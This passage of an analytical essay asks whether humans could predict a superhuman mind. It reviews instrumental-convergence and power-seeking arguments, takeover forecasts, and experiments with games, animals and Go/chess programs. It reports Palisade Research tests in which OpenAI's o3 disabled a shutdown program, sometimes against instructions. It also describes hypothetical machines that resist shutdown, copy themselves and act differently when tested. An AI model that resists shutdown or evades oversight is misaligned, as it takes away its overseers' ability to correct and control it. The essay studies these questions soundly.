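But the world offers more possibilities than a chessboard. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. We would have no such assurance about a greater mind that could act anywhere. We might know what it wanted and still be unable to list the places where it could act.

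### Learning what a greater mind wants

We know a chess player's goal from the rules of the game, but we would have to learn a greater mind's goal in some other way.

Arbital suggests that if we can briefly describe the results of a mind's past actions, we might guess that those results are its goal and expect similar ones in future. Someone who knew nothing about chess could learn from watching a few hundred games that players try to trap the enemy king. But many goals fit the same record. A mind that wants to cure diseases and a mind that wants people to trust it might both spend ten years curing diseases, and then do very different things once everybody trusts them.

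We might also be able to predict a greater mind's goals from the values of the people who made it. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom argued that people will create the first greater minds, or become them, and should therefore be able to influence what those minds value. Such minds would have the technology to make the world fit their values. So if we knew what the most influential people valued when the first greater minds appeared, we could predict roughly where history would end up.

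Bostrom pictured a small number of "tracks", each leading to a world that contains as much as possible of some value. He admitted that knowing the track might not tell us much. Even if we knew that a greater mind wanted the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to calculate how it should arrange matter to achieve that, or to imagine living in such a universe.

He also recognised that the makers might, through a serious mistake, create a mind with values they never intended. He wrote that a greater mind whose only purpose is to turn the universe into park benches is not implausible, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. His doubt made more sense when people expected to write a machine's goals into its program. Developers of today's language models adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can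 reliably read the system's goals from those numbers, so a mind could behave exactly as its makers hoped in training and still want something else.

Bostrom's other two predictions don't require us to know the makers' values. If several independent greater minds competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable, though he suspected there might be only one such mind. This prediction resembles the argument from rivalry among living things. He also expected a greater mind to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because more matter and energy would let it have more of almost anything it might want. A mind that wanted to tend one small garden would have much less reason to spread.

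### Means that suit many ends

Omohundro (2008) made a general argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives*, starting with a robot built to play chess. He argued that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things even though nobody had programmed it to, because it can't win games while it is off and would win more with more computers.

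Omohundro argued that advanced systems of any design would try to improve themselves, use resources efficiently and, with some exceptions, keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk about the paper, he claimed that "almost every" sufficiently powerful system would arrive at a particular architecture by learning and improving itself.

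Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't infer what a mind wants from how intelligent it is. But he also argued that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, a claim now known as instrumental convergence. His list of these means resembles Omohundro's and includes better technology.

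Arbital illustrates the reasoning with a reverse case, in which we might be more certain of aliens' methods than of their goals. If we found a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that the pipes are made of metal to keep their shape and that the cables carry electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the aliens used the power for.

Bostrom warned that instrumental convergence doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because the agent may think of ways to gain resources that never occur to us. A medieval farmer could have guessed that people in our century would want energy, but would hardly have expected us to get it from uranium.

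LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. Nobody disputes that such goals are possible, so the question is how common they would be.

### Counting goals

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues tried to answer that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example illustrates their argument.

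Suppose a machine can either let somebody switch it off or stay on, and if it stays on, it can paint, garden or play chess. The machine's goal gives each of these four possible endings a value. We can assign any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the endings in 24 ways. In six of these, being off gets the highest value, so the machine does best to accept being switched off. In the other 18, painting, gardening or chess gets the highest value, so the machine does best to stay on.

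Whatever four different numbers we choose as the values, three quarters of the ways to assign them to the endings give the machine a reason to stay on, even if it has no special attachment to its own existence. This is because staying on keeps three endings available, while being off allows only one.

Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. Roughly, suppose one choice keeps open possibilities that match everything another choice offers, and adds more. Then for at least half of the ways to shuffle a goal's values among the possibilities, the first choice is at least as good as the second. They call keeping possibilities open "power". The theorem applies to many environments in which somebody can shut an agent down.

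The theorem is about an agent that always makes the best possible choice for its goal. A greater mind might come closer to that than any person does, but it could still make many mistakes. Turner himself later warned that results about such agents could mislead people about the systems developers train.

Also, the fact that a machine would resist being switched off in 18 of the 24 arrangements means a 75 per cent probability of resistance only if each arrangement is equally likely to be its goal. That assumption is unjustified because nobody chooses a machine's goals by shuffling. If its designers succeeded in making it value being off whenever they wanted it off, its goal would be one of the other six, and knowing about the 18 wouldn't help us predict what it would do.

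The count also depends on how we describe the endings. If we treat painting, gardening and chess as a single ending called "being busy", staying on is the better choice in only half of the arrangements. The theorem takes the list of possibilities as given, so anyone who applies it to the real world has to justify the list they use.

### From a tendency to a forecast

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask which kinds of choice become more likely when an agent rationally pursues desires chosen at random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and allowing itself more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving itself. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that a greater mind would probably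 cause a catastrophe.

The second bias is useful to forecasters, because knowing an agent's goal today helps little if the goal will be different next year. But a bias may be too small to support a forecast. If an agent has a thousand options and randomly chosen desires double the chance that it picks a particular one, it will still almost certainly pick another.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that artificial agents would try to disempower humanity. Even the example of the four endings shows one gap. The machine has a reason to stay on, but it could do that by asking people not to switch it off. We can't predict that it would take control of a power station without further assumptions about what it can do and who might stop it.

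Defenders can reply without counting goals or assuming anything about how they are distributed. They can name a specific goal and ask what it requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody destroys it. But the argument works only if the robot believes that the coffee won't arrive without it. If a faster robot is waiting to take over the errand, a robot that cares only about the coffee should let us switch it off.

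A second reply concerns the goals people are likely to give machines. Companies want machines that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and such a machine has more reason than a randomly chosen one to avoid interruptions and secure what it needs. This is a better argument than counting because it is based on a real process that shapes machines' goals. But the same companies want machines that stop when told to, so we can't settle the matter without knowing how well they can achieve both.

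Omohundro's definition already allowed for this, since it says a drive will be present unless someone counteracts it. He is therefore predicting what happens if an agent's makers do nothing, or try to counteract the drive and fail. For any actual agent, we need to know what its makers did and whether it worked. Similarly, an insurer who knows how often new drivers have accidents should give that figure less weight after watching a particular driver for a year.

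Experiments by two groups in 2025 show how much such details can matter. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown program and carried on, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, and the models stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some newer models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

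Palisade's results give some support to Omohundro's argument, because a model that hasn't finished its task has the reason he described to stay on. The DeepMind experiment shows that the forecast can reverse when somebody states the goal more carefully. Neither group tested a mind greater than a human's. A model might also disable a shutdown program because it learned in training to remove whatever blocks a task, without reasoning about its own survival.

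### Ice cubes and endpoints

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an endpoint can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. Similarly, they predict that everybody will die if anyone builds a greater mind with anything like present methods, though they don't claim to know how or when it would defeat humanity.

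Every forecast of this type needs a goal, including Yudkowsky and Soares's. They think training gives an AI strange preferences that its makers neither intended nor foresaw. They don't try to say what these preferences would be, but they argue that hardly any would be best satisfied by a world with living, flourishing people in it, and that a greater mind would use the Earth's matter and energy for something else.

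This is harder to establish than Kasparov's victory, because a chess forecaster knows that Kasparov wants to win and has seen him win many games. Yudkowsky and Soares know neither the goal nor the record of the mind they describe, so they have to rely on a claim about nearly all the goals it might have.

An ice cube melts in hot water because vastly more arrangements of the molecules are liquid than frozen, and physicists have well-tested grounds for treating the arrangements as equally likely. The counting argument has the same structure, but there is no comparable theory of which goals training produces. If training usually produced goals close to the intended ones, it wouldn't matter that most conceivable goals are fatal to us.

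Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made a different objection in her review of the book. She argued that its case assumes a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't do enough to defend this assumption. If machines improve gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker ones before a greater mind exists. In her view, how machines improve affects the outcome, so we can't ignore it when predicting that outcome.

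Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, however gradual the improvement, there will be a first machine that could defeat us if it tried, and methods that worked on less capable machines may fail on that one. This is a good reason not to rely on earlier successes, but it doesn't show that the methods will fail. The ice melts whatever route its molecules take, but people can still change the goals of a machine they haven't yet built.

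### What each side keeps

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this. The middle position includes the sound part of Yampolskiy's proof, that nobody can consistently name a greater mind's best moves without help. Yampolskiy thinks such a mind's actions are unpredictable, but he writes in his conclusion that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, although their final goals can be completely arbitrary. That is a stronger prediction than Gallow's analysis supports. Sceptics must give up the claim that a greater mind is completely unknowable, since we could know how some of its contests would end.

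Hanson and Deutsch thought that people could come to understand a greater mind's ideas. Correctly forecasting what such a mind will achieve supports their view less than it might seem to, because the forecast doesn't require that understanding. A passenger can correctly predict that his driver will reach the airport on time without being able to drive there himself.

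## What experiments show about modelling weaker and stronger minds

If the subtraction argument is right, people should be good at predicting those who know less or think less far ahead than they do, and bad at predicting those who know more or think further ahead. Nobody can test this with a greater-than-human mind, but economists have matched students against opponents the students believed were cleverer, psychologists have asked experts to predict beginners, and many researchers have tried to find out what animals understand about us.

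### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In one game that economists use, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The best number depends on what everybody else picks, so each player has to guess how the others think.

Players who pick at random will average about 50. Anyone who expects this should guess 33, and anyone who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22. A third step of reasoning gives 15. Economists call the number of steps a player takes the player's level, and a player at level *k* guesses 50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>.

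Since the average can't exceed 100, no guess above 67 makes sense. If everybody sees that, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and so on towards 0. Perfect reasoners who were sure that the others were perfect too would all choose 0. But Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that real groups typically average between 20 and 35.

In one game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who worked everything out and chose 0 loses. A greater mind that wanted to beat ordinary people would therefore guess about 20, and nobody could tell from that number that it was cleverer than an ordinary player who guessed the same.

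### A model in which everybody looks down

Camerer and his colleagues developed the cognitive hierarchy model to predict what real players do. It starts with players who choose at random. A one-step thinker assumes that everybody else is random and makes the best reply. A two-step thinker assumes that the others are a mixture of random players and one-step thinkers, and so on. Each player knows the relative numbers of the types below her, but believes that nobody else thinks as far as she does.

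The average number of steps, τ, determines how common each type is. The share of players who take *k* steps is e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. If τ is 1.5, about 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, and the rest take more. A two-step thinker assumes that all her opponents belong to the first two groups. She expects 40 per cent of them to guess 50 on average and 60 per cent to guess 33, for an overall average of 40, so she guesses 27.

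Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games and found a median of 1.55, with half the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. Estimates for the guessing game varied a good deal between groups of players.

| Players | Average guess | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| People with economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
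| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Some of these samples were small (20 chief executives took part), and the differences may not all reflect ability. For example, game theorists have good reason to guess low when playing other game theorists, whatever they would guess against other opponents.

Camerer and colleagues' model assumes that people can't imagine anyone who thinks further than they do. They didn't test this assumption, so the model's success doesn't show that it's true. They found it plausible because people don't always recognise the limits of their own brains and tend to be overconfident about their relative skill.

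The choices alone can't show whether a player thinks others reason further than she does. Suppose a woman takes two steps of reasoning and suspects that the others take five, but can't work out what a five-step thinker would guess. She will probably give the best answer she has, 27, which is the same answer she would have given if she had thought herself the cleverest player.

In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked some participants to predict how others had played. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who made the best reply to them, which supports the idea that people picture a mixture of levels of reasoning. To find out whether people can picture levels above their own, an experimenter has to convince participants that their opponents are better than they are.

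### Students against graduate students

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had 329 undergraduates play the guessing game in groups of eight for a $10 prize. Some played each other. Others played against the recorded choices of seven economics graduate students, and knew that these opponents had training in such games. A third set played against seven computers that chose at random.

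The undergraduates guessed 35.1 on average when playing against each other and 28.6 when playing against the graduate students. None of them guessed below 1 against other undergraduates, but a tenth did against the graduate students, presumably because they expected trained opponents to follow the argument all the way to zero.

The best reply to the computers is about 31.8, the solution to *x* = (2/3)(350 + *x*)/8. It is a little below 33 because a player's own guess counts towards the average. The students who faced computers averaged 34.3, but only 49 per cent chose a number between 30 and 37. A machine that picks numbers at random is about the simplest opponent there could be, and about half of these students didn't find a good reply to it. Some may have stumbled over the arithmetic or not cared about the $10, but the result hardly suggests that people model weaker minds automatically.

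Another 54 students made eight guesses each, for groups that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. The guesses of 24 students changed in no consistent direction. Another 23 lowered their guesses from an average of 34.3 to 16.2 as graduate students replaced computers.

The graduates' guesses seem to have averaged 24.3. Agranov and colleagues estimate that the 23 students expected an average of 14.8, which would mean they overrated the graduates. But by the paper's own formula for the best reply, a student who expected 14.8 should have guessed about 9, while 16.2 is the best reply to opponents who average about 25. By that measure, the students who responded at all judged their better-trained opponents almost exactly right.

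So people can adjust upward when they have a reason to, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were modelling minds that could out-think them. A student who guesses 22 among her friends may be able to take five steps of reasoning but stop at two because she expects her friends to stop at one. When she hears that her opponents are graduates, she uses more of the steps she could already take. Agranov and colleagues suggest another possibility. The student was at her limit, supposes that the graduates go one step further, and then takes one more step herself to beat them. They note that this only requires her to apply the same rule again.

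### What people believe and what they can work out

Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, found a way to separate a player's own limit from her beliefs about her opponent. They had students in Barcelona play a different game. Two players each pick a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who picks exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and if both pick the same number, each gets 10 extra.

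A player who ignores the opponent picks 20. One who expects 20 picks 19, one who expects 19 picks 18, and so on down to 11. Each number above 11 therefore corresponds to one level of reasoning, with lower numbers indicating deeper levels.

Alaoui and Penta labelled 120 students, half by subject ("math and sciences" or "humanities") and half by whether they had scored high or low on a test of strategic reasoning. The students' choices suggested that, whatever their own label, they thought the science students and high scorers reasoned more deeply. Those two groups can be called the strong-label students and the other two the weak-label students, though these terms reflect only what the students believed about each other.

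Eighty of the students then had a tutorial that explained the chain of replies down to 11, and played again against opponents who hadn't had it. Because the opponents hadn't changed, a student who had picked 17 only because she expected her opponent to pick 18 had no reason to pick anything else, but one who had picked 17 because she couldn't follow the chain any further now had a reason to change.

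| Player | Opponent | Change in average choice after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Strong label | Strong label | −0.71 |
| Strong label | Weak label | No significant change |
| Weak label | Weak label | −0.85 |
| Weak label | Strong label | −1.92 |

The weak-label students changed most, by almost two levels, when they faced opponents they considered cleverer. Many of them seem to have expected those opponents to reason more deeply than they could, and to have played at their own limit because they could do no better. The cognitive hierarchy model does not allow for players who expect their opponents to out-reason them.

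The strong-label students had the same tutorial, and it made no significant difference to how they played against weak-label opponents. This is some evidence that the tutorial didn't simply suggest the number 11 to everybody. Presumably the strong-label students could already reason further than they thought they needed to. But the suggestion may have had more effect on the weak-label students.

A second experiment, with 60 students, had no labels, and the tutorial made no significant difference. These students had apparently been acting on their beliefs about a typical opponent, not at the limit of their own understanding. Camerer and colleagues may therefore be right that people by default expect a stranger to think less far than they do. We seem to imagine a deeper thinker only when given a reason.

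The limit also changed with the stakes. When Alaoui and Penta raised only the player's own bonus from 20 tokens to 80, the 60 students chose somewhat lower numbers, although the evidence for this shift was borderline. When the opponent's bonus rose as well, the students' choices fell by a further 0.55 on average. They evidently realised that an opponent with more to gain would think harder. Alaoui and Penta had proposed in an earlier paper, *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), that people behave as if they weigh the benefit of another step of thinking against the mental effort it takes.

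These results give some support to both sides of the debate. The sceptic is right that there is an asymmetry, because the strong-label students could play at a shallow level when it suited them, while many weak-label students couldn't play at a deep one. The weak-label students also faced Vingean uncertainty about what their opponents would choose. But a single tutorial removed much of the difficulty, which suggests that they lacked instruction more than ability.

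### What animals predict about us

Dogs have had to deal with humans, who are cleverer than they are, for thousands of years. To test whether dogs can follow pointing, an experimenter usually hides food in one of two containers and points to the right one. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2002 that dogs were better at this than chimpanzees, and that even puppies with little experience of people could do it. Other researchers later found that some hand-raised wolves follow pointing too, so it is unclear how much of the skill comes from breeding rather than upbringing.

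Dogs also notice whether we are paying attention. In a 2003 experiment by Josep Call and colleagues, a person forbade dogs to take food. The dogs took less of it when she watched them than when she shut her eyes, turned her back or played a computer game.

Dogs may even distinguish a person who won't do something from one who can't. In 2021 Britta Schünemann and colleagues tested 51 dogs with an experimenter who passed treats through a gap in a transparent screen. Sometimes she pulled the treat back on purpose, and at other times she dropped it clumsily or found the gap blocked. The treat always ended up on her side, and the dog could walk round to get it. The dogs hesitated longer when she had withheld it deliberately. They might have recognised her intention, or they might have learned from other people that a certain kind of movement means the food is not for them.

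Whether chimpanzees appear to understand what people can see has depended on the test. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found in 1996 that young chimpanzees would beg for food from a person with a bucket over her head about as readily as from one who could see them. But when Hare and colleagues later had chimpanzees compete with a person for food, the animals tended to approach by a route the person couldn't see. An animal may understand more than it shows in a test that seemed natural to the human who designed it.

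The best evidence that apes can use their own minds to predict others comes from an experiment by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019), who gave apes experience with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some of the apes learned that they could see through it from close up, while others had a version that really was opaque. All of them then watched a film in which somebody moved an object while an actor was behind the barrier. The apes that had found it opaque tended to look towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be. They had never seen a person behind such a barrier, so they must have drawn on their own experience behind it, as we would expect if the simulation account is right.

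All these successes involve abilities that the animals share with us. Dogs and apes see things, want food and reach for it. When a dog correctly judges that a woman can't see it steal a sausage, the same judgment would be equally true of another dog in her position. None of the animals showed any sign of understanding that the people were running an experiment.

Elephants come closer to modelling upward. In Kenya, Maasai men sometimes spear elephants, while Kamba men, who mostly farm, are less of a threat. Karen McComb and colleagues reported in 2014 on playing recordings of men from both groups to elephant families in Amboseli National Park. The elephants were more likely to bunch together and retreat when they heard Maasai men than when they heard Kamba men, or Maasai women and boys. They don't understand cattle herding or why anyone would want to kill them, but they had learned which voices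 to avoid. Like the butterfly's instincts, that knowledge wouldn't protect them from a new kind of danger.

### The horse that could read people

A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany in the early 1900s because he seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner or a visitor asked him a sum, he tapped out the answer with his hoof. Some visitors got correct answers when the owner wasn't there, which seemed to rule out a trick.

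The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got the answer wrong if the questioner didn't know it or if Hans couldn't see him. People who knew the answer tensed slightly when Hans began tapping. When he reached the right number, they moved their heads slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst found it hard not to give the signal even after he knew about it.

Hans the horse could tell when a person was about to be satisfied, although he had no notion of what a sum was. In that narrow matter he knew his questioners better than they knew themselves. The questioners were modelling a weaker mind, and they got it badly wrong by assuming that he thought like a young schoolboy.

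### The curse of knowledge

People find it hard to ignore what they know when they predict what somebody who doesn't know it will think. Psychologists and economists call this "the curse of knowledge", a name that Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber gave it in a 1989 paper. They told students what real companies had earned, then asked them to estimate how less informed people had forecast those earnings. The students' estimates leaned towards the true figures, although the students had a financial reason to be accurate. When they traded on their estimates in a market, the bias fell by about half.

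In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and predict whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners identified only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and couldn't imagine what the taps sounded like without it.

Most adults do well enough at working out where someone will look for an object that was moved in her absence, but even in this simplest case of subtraction of knowledge, what they know can interfere. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) told students about a girl who leaves her violin in one of several boxes, and whose sister moves it while she is out. Students who knew which box now held the violin were less confident that the girl would look in the original one, at least when she had a plausible reason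 to try the new one. Later researchers repeated the study with many more people and found a much smaller effect.

Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts, people with moderate experience, and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts underestimated the time and predicted it less accurately than the people with moderate experience. In a second study, she varied people's expertise herself, and those with more expertise again made worse predictions. Methods meant to correct this bias did little to help the experts.

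This is awkward for the sceptic's subtraction argument, which implies that experts should predict novices best because they know everything novices know and more. Someone who has done a task a thousand times no longer notices most of its steps, so she can't leave them out when she imagines a novice. People with intermediate experience still remember what was confusing.

If distance makes modelling harder in both directions, a greater mind could also have trouble modelling us. It might give an explanation that it found clear but that left out a step no human could work out. A mind that was also better than us at teaching would presumably notice that we hadn't understood and try again, as good human teachers do.

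### Human thoughts in other animals

People are quick to see minds like their own, even in things that have no mind. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the students described it as a story about characters who chased, bullied and hid from each other.

The mistake is harder to spot with animals, which do have minds. Many owners say their dog looks guilty after misbehaving. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then controlled whether the dog ate the treat and whether the returning owner was told the truth about it. The dogs looked "guilty" when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. If anything, scolded dogs that had obeyed showed the look more strongly. The owners had taken for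 guilt what was probably a response to their anger.

Horowitz showed that a dog's guilty look is no evidence that it feels guilt, though she didn't show that dogs never feel it. Her finding still counts against the idea that owners can understand a dog by imagining a simpler version of themselves.

We also make the opposite mistake and underestimate animals. For years, elephants did poorly on tests that required them to reach food with a stick. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues described Kandula, an elephant at the National Zoo in Washington, who ignored the sticks. When he was given a large plastic cube, he rolled it under fruit that hung out of reach and stood on it. Earlier experimenters had in effect treated the trunk as an arm, but the researchers suggested that an elephant looking for food doesn't want to hold a stick because it uses its trunk to smell and feel.

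People therefore model weaker minds much less accurately than the sceptic assumes, but they can correct their errors. Hinds timed the novices, Pfungst hid the questioner, and researchers later gave the elephant a cube. In each case, they succeeded by testing their guesses against what the person or animal did, as the theory account implies they should. To some extent, we could also test our predictions about a greater mind against what it did. But this wouldn't give us the ideas we lacked, and the mind might notice the testing and behave differently.

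### How different the gaps are

In the guessing game, the cleverest player repeats the same reasoning step as everybody else, but more times. A student who understands the step from 33 to 22 can also understand the step from 22 to 15 and, with a little more thought, see that the guesses approach zero. Results from such games therefore apply mainly to a greater mind that carries familiar reasoning further. No player in these experiments had to predict a new way of reasoning, such as that of a mathematician who solves a problem by inventing a new kind of number.

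The animal studies involve a larger gap between minds, but they may make our prospects look worse than they are, because unlike dogs, we could question a greater mind and design experiments on it. They may also make our prospects look better than they are. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, keeping the ones that got on with them, and a person who points at a bowl of food wants the dog to find it. We would have no such history with a greater mind, and it might not want us to understand it.

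A greater mind might differ from us less than we differ from dogs, or far more. The studies don't show which, because none of them tests a mind above the human level. They include no case in which people with language, records and plenty of time study something that reliably outperforms them. Chess and Go players have been in that position for years, but only within their games.

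## What people learned from machines that outperform them

Nobody has met a mind greater than a human's, but Go players, chess players and mathematicians have dealt with machines that outperform them at their own subject. Their experience is the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether people can predict or understand such a mind. The test is imperfect because these machines are ahead of people only in some fields. AlphaGo could only play Go. The language models that produced mathematical proofs in 2026 can do much more, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that such models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

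### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had long thought that pressing an opponent from there so early gave him too much secure territory along the fourth line.

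Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move. His fellow commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous autumn. He also found the move odd at first, then decided it was beautiful and said he had never seen a person play it. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied.

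AlphaGo won the game. Lee said afterwards that he was speechless and had never felt he was leading. He later said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Go players often call the move one of the most famous ever played.

This case tests two of the four tasks, prediction and understanding after the fact. The experts clearly failed to predict the move. It is harder to tell whether they understood it afterward, because people who know that a move won tend to find reasons to admire it. A better test is whether players could use the idea in their own games.

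AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, estimated that a person would have played move 37 about once in ten thousand games. Here a stronger player was predicting what weaker ones would do, and it was right. In the fourth game, though, AlphaGo failed to foresee Lee's best move, which it had given about the same odds. It then played badly and lost.

### How professional play changed

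Over the next few years, professional Go players took up moves that the strong programs often played. One was invading the corner early, at the point three lines in from both edges. Teachers had long told pupils to avoid this move.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) measured how decision quality changed across more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after its own choices. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about ten thousand per move.

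Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break from tradition and explore.

The improvement is good evidence that people can learn from a player far stronger than any of them, but weaker evidence that they understood what they learned. Somebody who memorised the openings the program plays most often, without knowing why they are good, would also score well when the same kind of program grades the moves. The timing also doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, although it is hard to think of an equally likely cause.

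Go players also had advantages that people facing a greater mind might lack. They could use a program to analyze any position as often as they liked, and the program wasn't designed to mislead them.

### A blind spot that people could learn to use

KataGo is a publicly available Go program that, at its stronger settings, plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. Although the second program didn't play Go well, it won more than 97 per cent of the games by drawing KataGo into serious blunders.

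The trick that people later learned relies on the rule that a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker first gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of KataGo's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it, though a decent human player would see the danger.

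Wang and colleagues report that human experts can use the attack to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. One of them, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He is a strong amateur, well below a top professional, and by the Elo formula he should have lost nearly every game.

Pelrine's was the weaker mind in this case, but he could predict what KataGo would miss. He didn't need to find better moves than KataGo in general, so the sound part of Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply. KataGo also evaluated its own position badly, which supports Kelly's view that a mind can be far ahead of us and still have gaps.

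But a program found the gap by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. People then studied the results; nobody had discovered the gap by thinking about how KataGo thinks. A greater mind might not let anyone experiment on it like this, and it would presumably notice if it kept losing in the same way. It might still be unable to fix the weakness, since Wang and colleagues found that even versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying problem.

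### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so it could develop ideas that no human had taught it. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and nobody labelled those numbers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess ideas in the numbers and then tried to teach them to people:

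1. They took positions in which AlphaZero had considered several continuations, and paired the one it preferred with one it had rejected.
2. They recorded the network's numbers along both continuations.
3. They searched for a set of weights, one for each number, that gave the preferred continuations a higher weighted total than the rejected ones. They favoured sets in which most of the weights were zero. Each set is a candidate concept.
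4. They showed positions that scored highly on the concept, with AlphaZero's choices, to an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new positions of the same kind.
5. They kept it only if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in games between people.

Suppose the network represented each continuation with only three numbers, which were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 for a preferred continuation and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for a rejected one. Multiplying them by weights of 1, 0 and 0 and adding the results gives totals of 0.9 and 0.3, so these weights distinguish the two continuations. A real concept has to distinguish many pairs at once, using far longer lists of numbers.

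Four leading grandmasters each solved puzzles that illustrated several of the concepts, without help. They then studied more positions of the same kinds along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have chosen. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

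This is the clearest of these tests of understanding after the fact, because the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen. AlphaZero gave them no explanation in words, so they had to work out from the moves alone what the positions had in common. That is harder than what Mark Twain had to do when somebody described our world to him.

Four players are too few to show how much other grandmasters would gain. No comparison group practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to that type of position. A player might also learn which move AlphaZero plays in such a position without being able to explain why it is good.

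The fourth step of the method also limits the result. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the version published in the journal PNAS, still covers only concepts that had passed a test of whether they could be taught to another program. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's new ideas are within human reach, but it could hardly have found one that isn't, because grandmasters never saw the candidates that failed the test. Each of those may have been meaningless, or may have been too difficult for the weaker program.

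### Checking a proof and seeing why it works

In chess and Go, the result of a game shows who was right. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and a person can be certain that a proof is correct without knowing this.

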